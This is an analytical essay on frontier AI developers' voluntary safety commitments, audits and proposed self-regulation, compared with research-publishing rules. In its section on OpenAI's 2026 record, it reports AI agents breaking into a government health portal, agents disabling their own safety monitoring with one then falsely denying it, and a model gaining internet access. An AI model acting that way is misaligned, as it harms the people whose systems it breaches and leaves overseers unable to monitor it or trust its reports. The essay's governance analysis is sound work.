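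The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed the commitments early also tended to score higher. These results don't show that joining the Forum makes a company more responsible, because the commitments suited large model developers better than companies such as Salesforce, and large developers publish more about their models anyway.

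Companies did worst on protecting model weights. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The 16 companies scored 17% on average, or about eight of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, and the other eleven companies earned none. The five could have earned 15 points, so even they had public evidence for only about half of what they had promised.

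Wang and colleagues counted missing public evidence as failure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. The scores therefore don't show that eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company may have good reasons not to reveal how it detects thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. For the other seven, they tested whether companies had shown that they kept their promises, which is stricter than testing whether they had kept them.

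The method could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. A company that described a security programme could earn the point even if the programme worked badly. The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did, since some would have tested their models and paid for bug reports anyway.

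The scores are now nearly two years old and are weak evidence of the companies' current conduct. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in December 2025, gave none of eight developers an overall grade above C+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its expert panel graded safety practices in general, so the grades don't directly update the 2024 scores. But both assessments found large differences between companies that had made similar promises.

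### A promise not to build

The companies made a more demanding promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. The framework had to include thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

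Companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks that year, or 60% of the eventual signatories. Anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline, but they faced no penalty.

The promise not to build is much harder to check. Each company sets its own threshold, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can therefore avoid having to stop by setting a high threshold or judging its safeguards generously. Outsiders can compare published thresholds, but they rarely see models that a company tests but doesn't release.

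Safety frameworks have affected what companies do. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied those protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It accepted this burden before any harm had occurred. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had made its promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders.

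### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written exceptions into their safety commitments that depend on what their competitors do. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because its own model would add little to the total risk. It said that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

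OpenAI included a similar clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

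The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on another model prevent few attacks. But the reasoning fails for accidents, because a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the damage when a company's own AI agents break into a computer system.

These clauses could also weaken safeguards across the industry. If one developer releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, a second may then reduce its safeguards to slightly more than none, which gives a third a reason to reduce its own. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

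Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the rule in its original policy against training models beyond a certain level of capability unless suitable safeguards were already in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *TIME*, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it both led the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. In exchange, it promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of safety goals.

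Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors pushed ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

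Kaplan's argument is a reasonable account of what one company can achieve. It is also a reason not to rely on a company's promise to stop. Such a promise matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when Anthropic decided that keeping its promise would be pointless. Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the original promise, so competition in 2026 was no surprise.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

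On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI in general. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the companies' signatories as Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI) and Greg Brockman (OpenAI). Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

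The developers agreed to four layers of "controls and audits". In early December, they and the White House's AI task force set a deadline for each layer, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

| Layer | What each company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | 31 January 2027 |
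| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External evaluator | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the work, receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems | 31 January 2027 |

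Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices. They acknowledged that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense, but said they would carry them out regardless.

In 2023, the companies mostly promised activities, such as testing and research. In the Joint Commitment, they also promised to have specific people check those activities, including people outside the company, which is an important improvement. Directors who receive an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing about the problem.

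The main weakness is that the auditors report to the company's board, not to the public. The four layers contain no threshold at which a company must stop training a model, and no minimum standard for the controls. A company could set weak controls, pass an audit showing that they worked as intended, and keep its promise. No deadline is set for completing an audit. The December deadline for external evaluation is only for setting up the partnership, and the controls that the evaluator will assess are due a month later.

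Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, although the agreement requires outside evaluators to assess them. LaCasse calls the December deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

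Reactions to the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI differed mostly over whether companies can be trusted to regulate themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers could reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start and not "the only thing we will ever do".

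It is too early to say whether the companies have kept this promise, because the first deadlines are still a few weeks away.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest set of promises came from a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from a Ghanaian newspaper, gives the headline wording of all ten principles. In substance, they are:

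1. Human progress depends on AI as an essential engine.
2. Caution makes sense when developing the most advanced AI.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those with power over AI have responsibilities and should be accountable.
5. Humans must remain accountable when the stakes are highest.
6. All of this applies to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
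8. Society should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should give people more fulfilling and dignified work.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

A company would find it hard to break most of these. The first is an opinion about technology, and the second doesn't specify how much caution is enough. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes the "practical implications" under each principle, which are more specific. For instance, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Someone refused treatment could find out whether such an appeal exists, but a hospital or court would usually have to provide it, not the company that trained the model.

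Other implications concern protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation, and building data centres with the support of local communities. The text also tells developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The industry's association with that admission is significant, but it does not commit any company to a particular test or safeguard.

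It is unclear who has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from these companies and Amazon who contributed to the work, but doesn't call them signatories. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles document has no list of signatories. George Osborne of OpenAI said the company "welcomed" the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them.

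The foundation wanted to offer values and limits against which companies and governments could judge their choices, and said it did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). Thesis9 sees some use in this, because journalists and campaigners can quote the principles at a company that acts against them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles. But he said recent cyber-attacks and threats to encryption showed that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens.

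### OpenAI's record in 2026

OpenAI has published a lot about its own failures in 2026, so its recent conduct is easier to judge than its rivals'.

Some of the evidence counts against the developers. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. Plaintiffs in a class action over the hack argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

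In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it failed to warn the government for about three months. If it found out much later, its monitoring had missed the break-in.

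The delay may not have technically broken any promise. In 2023, OpenAI committed to share information about safety risks with governments, but the commitment set no deadline and did not specifically require a company to notify the victim of a breach. A promise this vague can require little of a company even when most people would think its duty was obvious.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months later. On 20 October, OpenAI described two newer cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said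 the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

The 19 cases don't show that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors, because a developer that neither looks for such incidents nor publishes them would have a cleaner record. The disclosures count in OpenAI's favour, although only OpenAI knows how many cases it left out.

OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI was in the middle of a pause when Brockman signed the Joint Commitment.

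The second pause is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, because eleven days without frontier training is a serious setback for a company in a close race. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a finished model before anything went wrong, since this pause followed an accident and ended once the company was satisfied with its own changes. The pause also weakens the claim that stopping is pointless unless rivals stop too, because OpenAI used the time to fix its containment, which was worth doing whatever its rivals did.

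In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before public release.

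A safety case is better than a checklist of tests because the developer has to explain why the results mean that the model is safe. A critic can then attack a specific step, for example by arguing that a test in a closed environment is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on the open internet. But the critic has to be able to read the argument. If OpenAI's own staff write and approve a safety case that nobody else sees, the public has to trust the company almost as much as it would without one.

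### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document it promised, but they usually can't check whether the document is accurate or whether staff follow it.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Report on models' capabilities and limits (2023) | Whether a report exists and when it appeared | Whether the company left out bad results |
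| Protect model weights (2023) | What the company has published about its security | Whether the security works, unless someone steals the weights |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | The text, and how it differs from earlier versions | Whether staff follow it |
| Not develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous (2024) | Which models the company releases | Which models it trains but keeps internal, and how it judged their risks |
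| Appoint an external evaluator and a board committee (2026) | Their names, if the company publishes them | What they found and whether the company acted on it |
| Be safe, honest and transparent by design (2026) | How released models behave | Whether a company has met the principle, since it sets no standard |

Some of the hidden promises would be fairly easy to verify if companies cooperated. An auditor could order a halt at a random time and check whether the model's output stopped within 35 seconds. Auditors could also inspect who has access to the weights and publish only whether the controls met a stated standard, which would give a thief very little useful information.

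Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make specific promises suited to the kind of company making them, and publish evidence of what they have done, for example in a report six months later. For the Joint Commitment, that report would come at the end of March 2027, two months after the final deadline. In it, each company could name its evaluator and the members of its board committee, summarise any audit it had completed and list the problems it had not yet fixed.

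## Where does the comparison between science and frontier AI hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for incentives, since researchers and AI companies are both tempted to break a rule when following it is burdensome and nobody is likely to notice. It fails mainly because an author needs an editor to accept a paper, while a frontier developer can usually train and release a model without anyone's permission. A developer's mistakes can also do more harm to outsiders, some of it permanent.

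### The two settings side by side

| Feature | Research publishing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Millions of authors and thousands of journals | A handful of developers |
| Whose approval they need | An editor's or a conference's | In the United States, usually nobody's |
| Cost of compliance | Minutes for a disclosure, hours for a review | Weeks of delay, and sometimes a lost product |
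| Ease of detection | Easy for an invented reference, hard for undisclosed AI use | Easy for a missing document, hard for a skipped internal test |
| Penalty | Rejection, retraction or a temporary ban | Bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly readers and honest competitors, sometimes patients | Often people with no connection to the developer |
| Whether anyone can correct a mistake | Usually, at least in part | Sometimes, but nobody can recall stolen data or model weights |
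| Pressure from rivals | A race for credit and jobs | A race for customers, investment and better models |

In publishing, authors have to follow the rules and editors enforce them. A frontier developer enforces the rules it has to follow, so it is more like the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 than like an author.

The difference in who gets hurt is one of degree. A misleading drug trial can harm patients who never read it, but most breaches of journals' AI rules waste readers' time or give a dishonest author an unfair advantage. The Australian government had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, yet in September 2026 OpenAI had to apologise to it and name four agencies whose systems the models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

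A journal that retracts a paper at least knows which paper to retract, but AI developers sometimes don't know what they need to correct. According to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026), OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done two months after it disclosed the hack of Hugging Face.

### When does it pay to obey?

A simple model shows how several of these features work together. Suppose an actor cares only about its own interests. It obeys a rule when

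C < p × F + R

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the penalty and R is the reputational gain from complying. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | C | p | F | R | p × F + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author decides whether to disclose AI use | $200 | 1% | $5,000 | $20 | $70 | Hides it |
| A reviewer decides whether to obey a ban on AI | $400 | 10% | $10,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Obeys |
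| A developer decides whether to run a safety test | $20 million | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | $10 million | Skips it |

The author is reluctant to disclose AI use mostly for fear that reviewers will think less of the paper. A harsher penalty would do little good, because with a 1% chance of detection it would have to exceed $18,000 to change the author's mind. Editors would do better to make disclosure less risky for authors.

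A reviewer who obeys the rule spends a day reading and writing, while one who is caught breaking it has their own paper rejected. Obeying is in the reviewer's interest as long as the chance of detection is above 4%. Yet hundreds of ICML reviewers broke a rule they had accepted, even though people knew about the conference's trap. They may have thought detection was unlikely, or not thought about it.

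The developer's $20 million cost consists of $4 million for staff and computing and $16 million in business lost to rivals during the delay. The test would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection rose above 15% or the penalty rose above $300 million.

This calculation leaves out the harm to other people. Suppose the test would eliminate a 1% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion. The expected harm from skipping it is $100 million, five times the cost of the test. A selfish developer would still skip it unless the law made the developer pay for the harm.

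If all rival developers run the test, none falls behind and each pays only the $4 million, so they have good reason to agree on a common rule. But any one of them can still gain a lead by secretly skipping the test, so the agreement works only if somebody can detect cheating. The medical editors who required trial registration could check a public registry, but AI developers have nothing comparable for internal safety tests.

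### What the model leaves out

People often obey rules that nobody could enforce against them. Khanna, Putterman and Song, for instance, disclosed AI's role in their spanning-tree proof when they could probably have hidden it. Under the model, this was a mistake unless they expected a large reputational gain. Professional conscience is a better explanation, but disclosure rates in journals are low, so conscience probably isn't strong enough to support a rule by itself.

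The model also assumes that people know the probabilities involved. Authors can only guess at their chance of an arXiv ban. A developer faces a harder problem, because it runs a safety test to find out whether its AI system is dangerous. Managers who sincerely believe the system is safe, perhaps wrongly, will expect the test to find nothing and will see only its cost.

The biggest omission for companies is their staff. An author can use a chatbot alone, but many employees are likely to know if a company skips a major test. Suppose 50 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, far above the 15% needed to make the developer run the test. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report falls to about 5%, and the developer again benefits from skipping the test. Protecting whistleblowers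 may therefore affect a company's behaviour more than a somewhat larger fine would.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave a broader argument against relying on developers' good intentions. Governments, companies and other bodies had by then published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks:

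1. Common aims. Doctors share the goal of improving patients' health and have a formal duty to act in their interests. The staff of an AI company owe their main duty to its shareholders.
2. Professional history. Medicine has developed its norms over centuries and revised them after scandals, such as the Tuskegee study of syphilis. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparably detailed account of what a good developer does.
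3. Proven methods. Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents help doctors turn a broad principle into a decision about a particular patient. AI developers have to work out for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires.
4. Accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose their licence. A professional body such as ACM can expel a programmer, who can then carry on working as before.

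He also cited a meta-analysis finding that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work unless organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) makes a similar case. It describes an experiment in which ACM's code had no detectable influence on how 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to ethical dilemmas. Answers to written dilemmas are weak evidence of what people do at work, but they give no reason to think that a code matters more under a tight deadline.

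Of the four supports, accountability seems to matter most. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences have no patients or licences and little more professional history than the developers, and many of them work in the same field. ICML could still punish them because it controlled something they wanted. Medical researchers have a long tradition of ethics, but they often switched outcomes when journals did little to stop them.

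Part of the argument is also weaker now than in 2019, because developers have more methods, including capability thresholds and safety cases, although nobody has shown that these prevent serious accidents. The problem of accountability has changed less. Mittelstadt observed that signing a code without enforceable duties has no drawback for a developer and can improve its reputation immediately. In the model above, the developer gets R for signing, so it has no further reason to comply.

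### Shared norms, staff pressure and small numbers

One could reply to Mittelstadt that researchers share norms even without a formal profession. In June 2026, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, with recommendations for researchers, companies and governments. It had just over 130 signatories at first (Gizmodo, *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*), and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed by the end of August (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A field can evidently agree on standards within weeks. But these are mostly norms about how to do mathematics, and most of the people who hold them don't decide what an AI company does.

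Employees are better placed to put pressure on a company and can sometimes change its decisions, but the company can usually overrule them. Mittelstadt found some hope in the protests at Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its staff. He also warned that employees who protest often suffer serious personal consequences, and organisers of a later walkout at Google said the company had retaliated against them. OpenAI reportedly ignored staff warnings about security before the Hugging Face hack.

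Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, proposed giving one employee more power by creating a regulated profession, the "AI Architect". The architect would certify a product much as a chartered engineer certifies a structure. An architect who certified an unsafe system could face disciplinary action or a lawsuit, and so would have a good reason to refuse. But a company would need the certificate only to call its product trustworthy, so it could still release the product without that label. A law requiring certification would prevent this. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI.

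The strongest reply is that a few companies can coordinate more easily than thousands of journals. Six signed the White House commitment of September 2026, and their leaders could meet and agree on a rule, much as a few medical editors were able to agree on trial registration. But while a small group can reach an agreement more easily, its size doesn't show whether anyone is secretly breaking it. The six are also all American, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out, so a foreign competitor could ignore the rule without breaking any promise.

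### Hundreds of proofs and no editor

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. It posted them in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, so no journal had to accept them first. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

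OpenAI had asked for advice beforehand, approaching several mathematicians about setting up an external board. They decided to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), the group's nine members take no payment from AI companies and accepted no limits on their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. AGMAI also says that it has no decision-making power at any company.

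The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its advice a week before the release. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. For companies that do so anyway, it recommends the following:

- Deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls.
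- Publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result.
- State how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.
- Have a computer check the proofs as far as possible.
- Pay for work that helps people understand the results, and let existing nonprofit institutions distribute the money.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which showed that it had made no publishable progress on more than 90% of them. It supplied complete computer-checked proofs for 42% of the results and promised to pay for workshops and conferences. But it gave prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, and it used its own repository while it looked for a community-run alternative. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* defended the testing that AGMAI had asked companies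 to stop, arguing that it helps the company develop better tools for scientists.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott might deprive the company of useful advice, but it would not have prevented the release. Like COPE, AGMAI could only advise. OpenAI accepted recommendations that were fairly easy to follow and rejected the one that would have restricted its research.

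In this case, the lack of a gatekeeper did limited damage because mathematicians can check a proof after publication. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Relying on checks after release is much riskier for a model that can break into computer systems, since the first error outsiders notice may be a break-in.

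### Who could hold back a model?

At present, the developer usually decides whether to release a model. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, Astra 6.1, because internal tests showed that it did not meet safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). This is better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident, because OpenAI gave up a finished product. The loss may have been fairly short-lived, however, since outside researchers were using a later version, 6.2 Astra, by November. OpenAI also chose the standards and ran the tests, and nobody could have stopped it from reaching the opposite conclusion.

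An outsider could act as a gatekeeper only if it controlled something a developer needs. Cloud providers control computing power, and they could refuse to host a model without evidence that it had passed certain tests. They could act quickly, and a developer can't easily move a large training run. But some developers own their data centres, and Google is both a cloud provider and a developer. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in AI companies that buy computing power from them. A provider that turned away a careless developer would lose revenue, possibly to a rival.

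Large customers such as governments, banks and hospitals could make safety evidence a condition of purchase. They buy enough software that ignoring the condition would be expensive for developers, especially if they all asked for the same evidence. A bank can't easily judge that evidence, though, so it would need an auditor it trusted. Customers also have little power over models that a company uses only internally.

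Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents, because they pay for them. They could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But they need data on past losses to set sensible prices, and there is hardly any for the worst AI accidents. The losses could also exceed what an insurer can pay. A rich company may go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it, and it has little need for cover if courts don't hold it liable.

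Investors can withhold money or vote out directors, and they will probably do so when poor safety threatens the company's value, for example by exposing it to a major lawsuit. When the danger falls mainly on outsiders, investors' interests are closer to those of the selfish developer in the model. Many investors also want the company to release its next product before its rivals do.

Of the possible enforcers, only governments can forbid a release and punish a company that goes ahead. So far, the US government has mostly chosen not to. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not publish the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Companies can decline to take part, and outsiders can't tell what passing would mean.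 Duball took the September commitment as a sign that the US would stick with self-regulation.

The external auditors that the companies have agreed to hire could become gatekeepers if a company needed their approval to release a model, but the September commitment does not require this approval.

A check before release would also come too late for some accidents. The research model that gained limited internet access in September was still inside OpenAI. Medical journal editors solved a similar problem by requiring researchers to register a trial before it began. A gatekeeper for AI would need to know about the most dangerous training runs and tests before they start. That would require much more access to a company than editors have ever had to a laboratory.

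## Could frontier AI developers run a self-regulatory body that works?

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning one for frontier AI. Such bodies have worked in other industries, but in the better cases companies had to join in order to operate, and a government regulator could step in if the body failed. The AI plan, as the press has described it, has neither feature.

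### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body for frontier AI. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. Hassabis wanted federal oversight and expected industry to provide most of the money. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

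The companies have publicly confirmed little about what became of this idea. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from reporters' unnamed sources.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a safety standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the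 year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

A Chinese financial journalist, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relayed the plan in more detail. The authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
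- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The last two tasks would fill gaps. A company that promises to protect its model weights currently decides for itself what that requires. The six companies that signed the White House commitment in September must find outside evaluators by the end of the year, but there is no agreed qualification for evaluators.

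Much was still undecided in September, including who could join and whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had enough resources. They did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments. The group had discussed prominent people for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Press reports did not say who would fund the authority. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

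The companies originally wanted federal oversight. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order, but 李 wrote that it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

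### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

Hassabis and the three companies took the regulator of American brokerage firms, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), as their model. FINRA, a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, licenses securities professionals and enforces rules on them (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

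FINRA's power comes mainly from the law. A firm that trades securities for the American public generally has to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar individuals from the industry. A barred broker can't just move to a rival, because the rival must belong to FINRA too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and hears appeals, which can then go to a federal court.

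| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | To include independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
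| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion of a firm or a lifetime bar for a person | Exclusion of a model from the US market | Not reported |

Hassabis's proposal would eventually have barred developers from selling a model that failed the body's tests. The September plan leaves out the government and seems to have dropped that rule too. A developer that disliked a result could presumably leave the authority and release the model anyway, much as a journal can leave COPE.

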